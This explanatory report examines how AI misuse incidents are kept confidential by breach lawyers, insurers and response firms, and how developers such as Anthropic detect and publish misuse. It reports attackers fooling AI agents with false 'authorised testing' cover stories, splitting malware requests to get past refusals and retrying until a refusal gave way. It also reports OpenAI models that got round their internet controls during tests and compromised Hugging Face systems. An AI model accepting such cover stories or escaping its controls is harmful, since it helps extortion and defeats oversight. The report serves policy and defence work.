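# Confidential handling of AI misuse incidents and what it costs shared knowledge

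## What confidential handling of an AI misuse incident means

AI misuse occurs when a person or group uses an AI system to harm others, for example by hacking, fraud, surveillance or weapons work. Developers, the companies that train AI models and usually run the services people use to access them, find a good deal of it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The analysis included only accounts whose activity the researchers knew in enough detail to classify.

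It is harder to learn about the organisations that were attacked. A company that has lost data to an attacker often brings in a lawyer, investigators and an insurer. Together they contain the damage, repair the systems and settle the claims, under contracts and legal rules that keep the facts from outsiders. This practice is confidential remediation. It is older than today's AI systems, and much of it is ordinary prudence, since a company in the middle of a break-in doesn't want the intruder to know what it has found. But the attacker's next target and the officials who write rules about AI may never learn that the attack happened, or that an AI system was involved.

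### An invented case

Suppose a man with modest technical skill wants to extort a haulage company with 400 employees. He buys a stolen access key to a commercial AI agent, a system in which a model works through a task over many steps and runs commands as it goes. He tells the agent that he is a security tester with the company's permission. Over one weekend, the agent scans the company's remote-access gateway, gets in with a password an employee had also used elsewhere, copies the payroll files and customer contracts, and drafts a note demanding $300,000.

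The finance director finds the note on Monday and rings the emergency line on the company's insurance policy. The call leads to breach counsel, an outside lawyer who takes charge of the response. Counsel hires a response firm to investigate and remove the intruder. Three weeks later, the company has paid a smaller sum, staff have received a letter about their payroll data, and everyone who worked on the case has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they learned. The letter does not mention an AI agent. The developer spotted the account on the Tuesday and banned it, but nobody there has spoken to anyone at the haulage company.

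Most of this is realistic. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and extort money from possibly 17 or more organisations in about a month, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. His standing instructions to the agent included a cover story about authorised security testing. The stolen key also has a precedent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole an AI access key during one intrusion and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. As for the phone call, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) drew on 69 interviews with investigators, insurers, lawyers and others, mostly about American practice, and found that a law firm typically answers the insurer's hotline.

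### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event that caused harm or breached a safeguard, and the haulage break-in did both. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The break-in meets this definition too. The paper counts intentional misuse as "use" and financial loss as harm to property.

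A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If the gateway had demanded a second login code and the man had given up, the haulage company would have had a near miss. A real one sits inside a larger crime that Anthropic described in 2026. A Russian-speaking extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every one failed. (He did break into an AI vendor's test environment on the way, which was an incident in its own right.)

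People who study AI incidents disagree about whether near misses count as incidents. Perset and Aranda classify them separately, as "hazards", while Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents. The choice matters because near misses are probably most of what there is to learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% did major harm. AI misuse may not follow the same proportions, but nobody can check. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

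Some definitions would treat the haulage case differently. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write down, before release, why a model poses no national-security risk. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would then count as an incident. If the developer had claimed that its agent could not help an amateur break into a real network, the haulage case would count even if the man had stolen nothing. At the other extreme, Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition used by AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies, which covers only an event that "becomes public". Under that definition, an event handled in complete confidence would not count as an incident.

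An uninstructed action is harmful or unauthorised behaviour by an AI agent that no person asked for, and it is not misuse. The best-known example dates from July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during internal tests of hacking ability, several of the company's models got round the controls that cut them off from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

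Misuse also fits neither of the two established kinds of reporting well. Safety reporting covers harm that an AI system does to people outside it. Security reporting, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), assumes a clear attacker and a clear victim, and the victim is the operator of the system under attack. In the haulage case, the AI system belonged to a third party, nobody broke into it, and it did roughly what its user told it to do.

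### Who learns what

Each party to the haulage case comes away with a different piece of it.

| Party | What it learns | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The man's prompts, the agent's actions, the account data behind the key | What the man did without the agent, what the company lost and paid |
| Response firm | Traces on the company's machines: logins, commands, copied files | The prompts, the account, the identity of the model |
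| Breach counsel | The company's whole file: the firm's findings, the ransom talks, the legal exposure | The developer's records, unless the developer hands them over |
| Insurer | The cost, and what counsel reports by phone | Most of the technical detail |
| Authority | At most a notice that a breach took place and whose data it touched | How the man got in, and that he used an AI agent |

Outsiders are most likely to overrate the developer's piece of the evidence. Guru and colleagues add the components of their risk score rather than multiply them, partly because they may see someone with clear criminal intent produce working malware but have no evidence that anyone deployed it. Multiplying would give that case a score of zero. Account data can also mislead, because a stolen key points to its rightful owner. Anthropic reports a month-long political hacking campaign that ran entirely on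 stolen keys, with the hacker's traffic mixed in with that of the customers who had paid for them.

The response firm has the opposite problem. It may infer from the speed of the commands that an agent issued them, but the traces may not show whose agent it was. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, after OpenAI's models acted on its systems without instruction. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions on its systems over a weekend, but did not know which model was behind them until OpenAI came forward. OpenAI had reason to look because it was testing its own models. A developer whose customer uses a model to steal may not know that a victim is trying to find out which model was involved.

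The evidence for the lower rows of the table comes from Woods and colleagues. One of the largest American cyber insurers told them it sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims, and the regulators they interviewed had largely stopped expecting to see one.

If anyone can combine the developer's information with the response firm's, it is the victim's counsel, and only when the developer gets in touch, as Anthropic says it did with victims of the extortionists with the stolen key. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes lawyers who coordinate every part of a victim's response. It traces that role partly to the promise that a lawyer can keep the findings confidential through legal privilege, the American rules that shield some legal communications and documents from opponents in court. But counsel owes a duty to the client and none to other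 haulage companies, so counsel is also the party least likely to share the combined information.

Aviation offers a rough idea of how much joining the developer's and the victim's accounts would add. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft striking wildlife in which one central system supplied most of the reports. Air traffic staff supplied another 7% and added detail to a further 7% that had already come in from elsewhere. The gain should be larger for AI misuse, because the developer and the victim see almost entirely different things, while a pilot and a controller see much the same event.

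### What outsiders want the facts for

Outsiders have four uses for incident facts, and the facts that serve one use may be no help with another.

The most urgent reason to share details of an incident is to warn others. Another haulage company could use the network addresses the man worked from, and another developer could use the wording of his cover story. Security staff call technical traces such as these addresses indicators of compromise. A warning can leave out the victim's name, but it has to go out quickly. In 2026, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product recognised it, so a file fingerprint from one week would be of little use for identifying the malware the next.

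Counting cases is slower work. Insurers, officials and researchers want to know how common AI-assisted extortion is and whether it is growing. They need only a few facts about each case, but they need the same facts every time and some idea of how many cases are missing. There is also no settled definition of a single case. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count harm that spreads from one model across many people or deployments. The 2025 extortion campaign, for example, was one operation in Anthropic's records and possibly 17 separate break-ins in the files of the victims' lawyers. Public tallies are based on even less information. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor as finding its cases in news reports, with public submissions still to come. A tally based on news reports would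 miss the haulage company's case, which no newspaper knows about.

To find the causes of an incident, an investigator needs detailed records from both the company and the developer. These records could explain why an old password opened the gateway and why the agent believed the cover story. Someone with only the company's file would recommend better logins, while someone with only the developer's logs would recommend a better filter. Both recommendations would be right, but neither person could judge which failure mattered more.

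The last use is to check that fixes work. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic began building a classifier, an automated filter, for that type of activity. To judge such a filter, outsiders would need to know about the attempts it stopped (mostly near misses) and the attacks it missed. The developer can count the stopped attempts, but missed attacks tend to surface only on victims' machines, where confidential remediation keeps the evidence from being shared.

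People also want incident facts so they can assign blame. The haulage company's staff might sue over their payroll data, and a regulator might fine the company. Wei and Heim treat accountability as a separate goal from learning and find that few reporting systems achieve both, because a company that expects to be penalized for what it reports will report less. In the haulage case, counsel is cautious much more because of a possible lawsuit than because of any wish to keep other hauliers from learning what happened.

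### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that discussions of AI incidents often blur. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper defines information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, which runs in several directions, depends on trust and aims at prevention. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority, usually required by law, after a particular event has crossed a set threshold. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it in real time.

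The response firm's removal of the man from the haulage company's network is response, and counsel's notice to the authority is reporting. If the developer sent the man's cover story to rival developers so that they could watch for it, that would be sharing. Confidential remediation is response with as little reporting as the law allows and almost no sharing.

The scheme needs one adjustment for misuse. The Forum assumes that the affected developer leads the response, but in a misuse incident the victim is someone else. The developer and the victim each run their own response, and often neither team knows about the other.

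The Forum also argues that near misses and minor events belong in voluntary sharing rather than compulsory reporting, and that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. This argument suits the Forum's members, who would carry those duties, but it is still fair because Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical American industries and found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary.

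Facts can leave private hands by several routes:

- Breach notification is a legal duty to tell authorities, affected people or investors about a security incident.
- Threat-intelligence sharing passes information about attackers and their methods between companies, or between companies and governments.
- Anonymised or legally protected reporting offers the person who reports either de-identification, the removal of details that would reveal who filed the report or whom it concerns, or a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use the report against them in stated ways.
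- AI incident-reporting rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, oblige AI companies to report certain serious events.
- Developers publish accounts of misuse on their own initiative.

Lawsuits, leaks and journalists account for some of the rest. In the haulage case, only breach notification has applied, and only because payroll files hold personal data. If the man had taken only the customer contracts, there might have been no notice either.

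## How lawyers, insurers and response firms keep an incident private

When the finance director of the fictional haulage company called the number on the insurance policy, she or he handed the case to specialists. They follow a routine, and at most steps they have a practical reason to write less down and tell fewer people.

Much of what outsiders know about how incidents are kept private comes from one research project. Woods and colleagues first interviewed 29 people about how the cyber-insurance market works, and counted the law firms and response firms that 24 insurers listed as approved suppliers in 2020 and 2022. They condensed the results into 12 short statements and presented them to practitioners in an online workshop with 61 viewers. Seventeen viewers commented, and they rejected one statement, that victims often replace their investigators halfway through. The second stage added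 40 interviews, 23 of them with lawyers, about what lawyers do to keep findings confidential. The lawyers would not join a workshop, so the researchers sent them a written summary to correct. Schwarcz and colleagues used the same 69 interviews for a longer legal analysis.

### The hotline and the panel

The lawyer who answers the hotline recommends a response firm from the insurer's panel, a list of firms whose fees the insurer has agreed to pay. A company can use a firm outside the panel, but it has to add that firm to the policy when it buys the cover and may have to pay the difference in price. Most policyholders take the recommendation, and a haulier with 400 employees and no incident plan would almost certainly do so.

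Insurers' panels concentrate the legal work in a few firms. Four law firms held 38% of the relationships with insurers, although they made up 6% of the law firms in the data, and the largest had a relationship with 80% of the insurers. These percentages come from counting names on insurers' websites, so they are more reliable than the interviewees' estimates. However, Woods and colleagues warn that some insurers publish no list and others rarely update theirs.

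Response firms are more numerous, with 151 on the 2020 lists. To join a panel, they typically accept about 30% less than the market rate. One firm exchanged documents with an insurer for more than a year and then gave up. Once a firm is on a panel, its next case depends on how much the lawyers liked its work on the last one. "For me the breach coach is the most important client," one investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues, using the trade's name for breach counsel.

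Some specialised law firms run thousands of incident responses a year, so they would be well placed to notice if the same AI-assisted trick turned up at ten companies in a month, but they owe each of those companies a duty of confidence.

### A contract written with a judge in mind

Almost every lawyer in the study routinely used a three-way contract between the victim, the law firm and the response firm, with a clause stating that the investigation serves the purpose of legal advice. The clause is there in case of a lawsuit, because anyone suing over a data breach will want the investigators' report. In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery.

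Legal privilege gives a company two grounds for refusing to disclose material about an incident. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and courts extend it to outside specialists whom a lawyer needs in order to advise. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect litigation. Attorney-client privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a company can't make a server log privileged by emailing it to a lawyer.

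Judges look at how people behaved as well as what they signed, so lawyers are also careful about how the investigation is run. Many lawyers end the victim's existing contract with a security company and draft a new one for the incident. A minority want a different firm, which then has to learn the network while the intruder may still be inside it. One lawyer now tells clients to pay investigators from the legal budget, because judges have treated payment from other budgets as a sign of an ordinary business purpose. All but one of the lawyers kept control through regular update meetings. The strictest insist on a copy of every email. Others let investigators ask IT staff for logs directly but join the call when the discussion turns to how someone set up the firewalls. Employees who know the network best may have to leave a call as soon as they have answered the question.

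Sending requests through a lawyer can slow an investigation. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that short-lived evidence may no longer exist by the time a request has gone through the lawyer and back.

### Findings that nobody writes down

Counsel also decides whether investigators write a report. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a written report, and about half routinely told investigators not to produce one. One lawyer explained that people will fight hard to get a report, so it is easier to say "I'm sorry, we don't have one."

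It is harder to say how rare reports have become. One response professional estimated that counsel asks for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to set out everything that had gone wrong. A lawyer estimated having written reports in about three-quarters of cases before a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, and in a quarter or fewer afterwards. Each figure is one person's estimate. A large insurer said it sees a forensic report in under 5% of claims, which is better evidence because it was describing its own business, but only for one company. Its figure also covers only the reports it sees, and an insurer may never see a report that does exist.

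When investigators do write a report, lawyers help to shape it. One lawyer tells them to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Most lawyers prefer to give security recommendations orally or on slides, because if a written report listed nine repairs and the client made only three, the list would help anyone suing after the next break-in.

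The insurer learns about the incident by phone. An insurance broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but refused to let them keep copies or take photographs. Insurers mostly accept this because they would also be paying for the lawsuit. Claims staff showed little interest in the reports, but the staff who set prices wanted them. One underwriter admitted to overhauling the company's approach to ransomware in 2020 from personal understanding, "not from real data". Schwarcz and colleagues also heard of some resistance. A foreign insurer refused to pay until it saw the report, and another insurer had drafted a policy term requiring customers to hand over everything their investigators wrote. Those were isolated cases in 2022, and the second insurer had not yet started pushing its term.

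Other potential victims get less information than the insurer does. When one breach lawyer asked opposing counsel for indicators of compromise, such as the addresses an intruder worked from, they refused. "That is a detriment to the entire community," the lawyer said. Such a list need not identify the victim or admit fault, so this secrecy goes well beyond what a defendant needs.

In the haulage case, the investigator might tell counsel that the man used an old password and that the pace of the commands suggests an AI agent. If the insurer asks only about the password, counsel might pass on only that, and the insurer would not hear about the suspected agent even though no one decided to hide it.

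### Paying and settling

One participant told Woods and colleagues of a regular arrangement in which one firm investigated, a second negotiated with the criminals and a third arranged the ransom payment. The firms divide the work because of legal risk, and one lawyer stayed out of negotiations for fear of breaching American sanctions. As a result, the people who know how the criminals got in may not be the people who negotiated with them.

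Customers or staff may then bring claims, but most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and many suits settle before discovery, when the other side could request the documents. If the settlement also requires both sides to keep quiet, the people who sued can't share what they learned. Settlement is the worst-documented step in the process because neither study counted settlements or looked at their terms.

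### The rulings that taught lawyers to avoid reports

After a hacker took data belonging to 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank roughly followed textbook advice. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report contained a timeline, an account of which defences had failed and a list of repairs. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them the report. The court found that the bank had not shown the report would have been different if no lawsuit had been expected. It also noted that Mandiant had been on retainer before the breach, and that the bank had shared the report with technical and management staff.

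Clark Hill, itself a law firm, lost a similar dispute seven months later. Wilson Sonsini's *Court Orders Production of Data Breach Forensic Report* (2021) describes the case, which a former client brought after a cyberattack led to the publication of his confidential information. Clark Hill argued that it had run two investigations, one for the business and one for its lawyers, and that the second was privileged. The court found no evidence that the supposed business investigator had done any work on the incident. Clark Hill had also shared the second investigation's report with its IT staff and the FBI, which the court took as a sign that the report served purposes other than litigation.

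Clark Hill's two-investigation argument came from a case that the retailer Target won in 2015. Target had actually run two investigations. Payment-card industry rules required one, and a separate team carried out the other for Target's lawyers, and the court protected that team's material. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that many others had wrongly treated this victory as a model to follow. None of the lawyers in the study ran double investigations, mainly because of the cost and because they did not think privilege required them. Some law firms still recommend them, including Debevoise, which lost the Capital One argument. Its *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) calls separate tracks potentially effective if they are truly separate.

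Companies have rarely won these privilege disputes. McGuireWoods' *Can Any Data Breach Investigation Report Deserve Protection?* counts Target's win among only a few, along with one in 2017 for the credit bureau Experian, whose investigators had delivered their report to outside counsel first. The health insurer Premera lost the same year because Mandiant's assignment stayed the same after lawyers took charge. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* adds two more companies that lost. Rutter's lost in 2021 partly because it had hired investigators before it knew whether there had been a breach, and so could hardly have been preparing for a lawsuit over one. In 2023, a court went further and refused to protect even emails between McMenamins and its lawyers if they concerned the facts of the attack and the investigators were copied in. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to assume that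 privilege will not apply to anything they send the investigators, and to speak to them by phone instead.

Shared knowledge suffers because judges are least willing to protect the most useful reports. Debevoise says a report is harder to protect if it recommends repairs or circulates widely among technical staff, and it advises clients to keep repair work out of the investigators' assignment. Warning others can also forfeit protection. The Legal Intelligencer's *How ‘FirstEnergy’ Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026) describes a 2023 ruling against a medical debt collector that had given a shortened analysis to outside parties who might themselves sue. The court held that the company had thereby given up work-product protection for the full report as well. A victim's lawyer who has read that ruling will hesitate to send business partners a helpful summary.

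In a recent bribery case, however, an appeals court protected a company's investigation files. Investors in FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, wanted the files from two internal investigations that followed bribery charges against a state politician. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* (2025), the trial court ordered the company to produce everything, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the order. National Law Review's *Court Decision Provides Guidance on Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) explains that protection depends on why a company began an investigation. If it did so to assess its legal exposure, it can later use the findings for business decisions without losing the protection. FirstEnergy also kept the protection after telling its auditor the conclusions.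 The ruling stands because no judge on the court asked for a rehearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors’ Info Bid* (2025).

Lawyers quickly argued that the same logic should cover break-ins. If judges agree, counsel could safely commission written reports again and share plain technical findings with outsiders who are unlikely to sue. But the decision binds only the federal trial courts in four states, and people suing over breaches will say that a break-in, unlike a bribery charge, starts as an IT problem rather than a legal one. A March 2026 article in The Legal Intelligencer cites no breach case that applied the ruling, and Debevoise's survey of the case law two months later does not mention it. For now, a cautious lawyer outside those states has little reason to go back to written reports.

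### The case for handling incidents this way

Lawyers have a serious argument that privilege protects candour. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, a law firm's guide for companies, says the aim of privilege is to protect frank deliberation that opponents could take out of context, not to hide bad facts. Early theories about a break-in are often wrong. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about a chief executive who was sure the intruder had come in through the IT director's computer. Timestamps later showed that the break-in had begun before anyone compromised that machine. An email setting out the chief executive's theory would have looked terrible in court, even though the theory was false.

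Panels also have advantages. A workshop participant called it a "HUGE benefit" that everyone on a panel already works together under agreed contracts and prices, so nobody has to negotiate them during a crisis. Woods and colleagues accept much of this and conclude that insurance has probably improved planning, especially for companies that would otherwise have had no plan. Lawyers also advise on which authorities to notify, which a haulage company, for example, would struggle to work out quickly by itself.

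Some interviewees saw no loss in speed or quality. Most of the lawyers doubted that clients would be less likely to act on spoken advice than on written advice. Several added that investigators' recommendations are often boilerplate or a pitch for the investigators' other products. Investigators countered that lawyers garble technical advice when they pass it on, and that IT managers need written advice to win a budget. The studies can't determine which side is right. Woods and colleagues reported such views as opinions because they did not trust people to blame their own profession for bad results.

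The candour argument is a good argument for privilege but a much weaker one for having no report. Lawyers turned to that practice when they stopped trusting privilege, and it leaves the client itself with nothing to consult a year later. Partly for this reason, Schwarcz and colleagues would combine stronger protection with compulsory disclosure. They also suspect that specialised breach firms exaggerate the danger of lawsuits because fear of lawsuits brings them work. However, the studies they cite to show that lawsuits are rare date from 2014 and 2021, and Greenberg Traurig reports a dramatic rise in breach suits since 2020, possibly because a Californian law allows damages of $100 to $750 per person without proof of loss. Counsel's caution looks more reasonable given that, if that law applied to the haulage company and all 400 of its employees lived in California, the maximum damages would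 be $300,000, the same amount the man demanded in his note.

### How far this applies to AI misuse

The interviews ended in 2022, and the researchers' lists of questions do not mention AI, so applying the findings to AI misuse is an inference. It is a fairly safe one for American cases like the haulage company's, because a company broken into by someone using an AI agent relies on the same insurance policy, calls the same hotline and has the same fear of a lawsuit. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide from the large insurer Chubb, tells companies to expect many AI incidents to produce familiar claims, such as fraud and privacy breaches. The inference is weaker outside the United States, whether or not AI is involved, because the researchers had only anecdotes from other countries. These suggested that lawyers take part there but are less central.

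The inference would fail if cyber policies stopped paying whenever the attacker had used AI, since the victim might then have no hotline to call. So far, though, Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* reports that cyber policies are one of the few types of insurance where insurers appear to be strengthening cover for AI-enabled attacks. Exclusions are spreading in other types of insurance. In January 2026, for example, the industry body that drafts standard American policy forms introduced a general liability exclusion for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick.

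*RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND read the policy documents that insurers file with regulators and found that most insurers neither explicitly covered nor explicitly excluded AI losses. The researchers identified this group by elimination, so its size is less certain than that of the group with written exclusions. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*) that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. Her company sells underwriters the evidence to price AI risk, so she has an interest in the problem looking urgent.

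Cyber cover could still narrow. In April 2026, insurers were worried that Anthropic's Mythos model, which finds software flaws quickly, could lead to break-ins at many of their customers at once. *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) reports that they were responding more through policy wordings and exclusions than through prices. By August they were also adapting policies to AI agents that go wrong without being instructed to, which is a separate problem from misuse, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). If exclusions did extend to AI-assisted attacks, secrecy might get worse, because a victim whose policy covered only attacks without AI would have a good reason not to find out whether an agent was involved. This is a guess based on incentives, not a documented practice.

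Fraud, such as faking a director's voice to persuade a clerk to send money, fits the hotline model less well than hacking does. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM in which deepfake payment fraud and an AI-related data breach fall under different policies, though the report does not identify which ones. Woods and colleagues studied only cyber insurance, so their findings may not apply to fraud claims on other kinds of policy. Those claims may involve no breach counsel or forensic investigation, which would leave even less to share.

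Insurers could in principle make up for some of the missing reports by publishing figures from their claims, but they can barely count losses involving AI. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in a yearly survey by the insurer Allianz, yet AI isn't among the top 20 causes in its claims data. According to Allianz, staff file the losses under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and most insurers aren't set up to track AI's part in a claim (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). The head of Allianz's new AI claims centre calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the claims data is too poor to show how large the unconfirmed losses are. Even a better count of "AI losses" wouldn't measure misuse, because the label also covers lawsuits against companies that exaggerated their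 use of AI.

Lawyers pass the investigators' findings to the insurer, but the investigators have not seen the attacker's prompts, so even an insurer with a column for AI misuse would have trouble filling it in.

Neither the interviews nor the breach rulings described above addressed whether logs of those prompts would survive, or whether a company or developer could withhold them as privileged. The closest comparison is with ordinary system logs. Schwarcz and colleagues, citing the Capital One case, note that people who sue over a breach can obtain records such as event logs and network diagrams. A prompt log looks similar because a developer's system creates it automatically, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. The log itself would therefore probably not be privileged, though an investigator's memo about it might be. A court could still disagree, especially if the user had been asking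 the model for help with a legal problem.

Preserving records may matter more than privilege, because a court can't order anyone to produce a log that no longer exists. Greenberg Traurig suggests that a company facing a serious breach consider a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting relevant records. But the hold covers the victim's own files, not the AI developer's logs. The haulage company's lawyer doesn't know which developer's model the man used, so can't tell whom to ask to keep the prompts. It is unclear how often anyone preserves prompts for a victim's benefit.

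Evidence on confidential settlements is similarly lacking. People harmed by AI misuse might settle with the company that lost their data, and that company might settle with a developer or another supplier, each time with a clause that forbids discussing the facts. Lawyers have strong reasons to use such clauses, but the 2023 studies give no figures for them, and the studies' interviews are too old to cover AI agents. Such settlements could be common despite the lack of known cases, because effective confidentiality clauses keep outsiders from learning about them.

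## How AI developers handle misuse of their own models

In the haulage case, the developer banned the man's account on the Tuesday without speaking to anyone at the company he had robbed. The developer's own staff direct this side of the response, rather than breach counsel or an insurer. They decide what to investigate, whom to warn and what to publish, so most of what outsiders know about the process comes from developers' own accounts.

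The main example is the report that Anthropic published on September 10, 2026. In *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Constantin (2026) called it the company's most detailed account of Claude misuse. It covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and it is illicit when done covertly and without permission. Anthropic gives code names to 39 groups and adds five biology cases without names. Seven of the 39 groups are Chinese AI labs that it accuses of illicit distillation, which mainly harms Anthropic itself.

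Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new and says they are not typical, so the counts don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Ten cases are classed as surveillance and only one as fraud, but fraud could easily be more common.

### From the first signal to the ban

An investigation can start with an automated filter. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to study mutations that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The filter had stopped every related exchange, so this was a near miss. Anthropic still investigated, partly because the work was meant for a military research institute, and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

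Other cases began with a tip. Investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner pointed Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A warning from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own service led Anthropic to find a political campaign in Kenya.

Filters work less well when each request looks harmless. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real users over two weeks. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from someone in Iran who was building malware, but the safeguards did worse when the same person split the work into small tasks. Investigators therefore have to review activity across sessions and accounts, which they can do only if the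 developer has kept the records.

They then work out which accounts are run by the same people. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Some users reveal who they are. Staff of Iranian propaganda bodies disguised their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their employers and jobs in their prompts. Events outside the service are much harder to establish. The operators of a platform that targeted Malaysian voters had a dashboard showing millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures because they came from the operators' own software. In the haulage case, the agent drafted the ransom note, so the developer's logs probably contain the company's name, but they would not show whether it paid.

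Banning accounts is simple but may achieve little. The operator of the virology platform was back within days. A group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write missile-guidance software had already built simulation tools that no longer depended on Claude. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop the system further, but it did not affect the system itself, which runs on local computers.

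Developers also use incidents of misuse to improve their safeguards. Anthropic usually builds detectors for the behaviour it has just seen, and it recently added filters for work on weapons and high-yield explosives. It openly reports some of its failures, including one in which Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing dissent, but produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for control after the user tried again. The company gives no error rates for its new filters, so outsiders can't tell how much its safeguards have improved.

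### Who gets a private warning

Anthropic generally says that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". In the dating-app case, it published some of the studio's web domains, a network address and the technical names of two apps. It gave Apple and Google the identities of the publishers in their app stores, and gave other AI developers its findings about their models, which the studio had used for images and short replies. In a case about a French advertising agency with roughly 70 fake news sites, it published a sample of the sites and made the full list available separately.

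A company with an established contact at Anthropic learns more than a haulier who reads only the public report, and probably learns it sooner. Developers can also warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum.

Victims come up much less often. Only the case study on the extortionists with the stolen key mentions contacting victims, and it doesn't specify how many Anthropic reached or how quickly. In the dating-app case, the company describes notifying app stores and other developers, but not the 25,000 people who had talked to the fake daters. It may have been unable to reach them because the studio held their accounts.

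A developer may hesitate to contact a victim because it may not know whether the break-in succeeded and has no contract with the company under attack. If the attacker used a stolen key, the customer who owns the key is also a victim. But a warning can help a great deal. If the developer had spotted the agent on the Saturday and called the haulage company, someone might have disconnected the gateway before the payroll files left. Even on the Tuesday, counsel would still have learned from a call whose agent it was.

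### What one case study gives a defender

The extortion case most closely resembles the haulage break-in, so it is a good test of how much a published case study helps. Anthropic suspects the attackers were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it.

| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Three aliases of a French-speaking member, the network addresses they worked from, their Telegram groups | Real names, the number of accounts banned |
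| Way in | Mostly stolen credentials, some of them found by searching 1.8 million Android apps | The name of the product in which they exploited a web flaw |
| Victims | The type of organisation, such as an airline, an energy company and a French retail chain | Names, and whether anyone paid |
| Speed | About three hours from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems | The dates of the break-ins |
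| Claude's part | AI agents did nearly all the work in one large theft | Which requests Claude refused, how Anthropic first noticed |

A security team can use the published facts to search its logs for the addresses, cancel any access tokens that its own apps expose, and plan to respond within hours. It can also follow Anthropic's advice to guard AI keys as carefully as any other key to its live systems.

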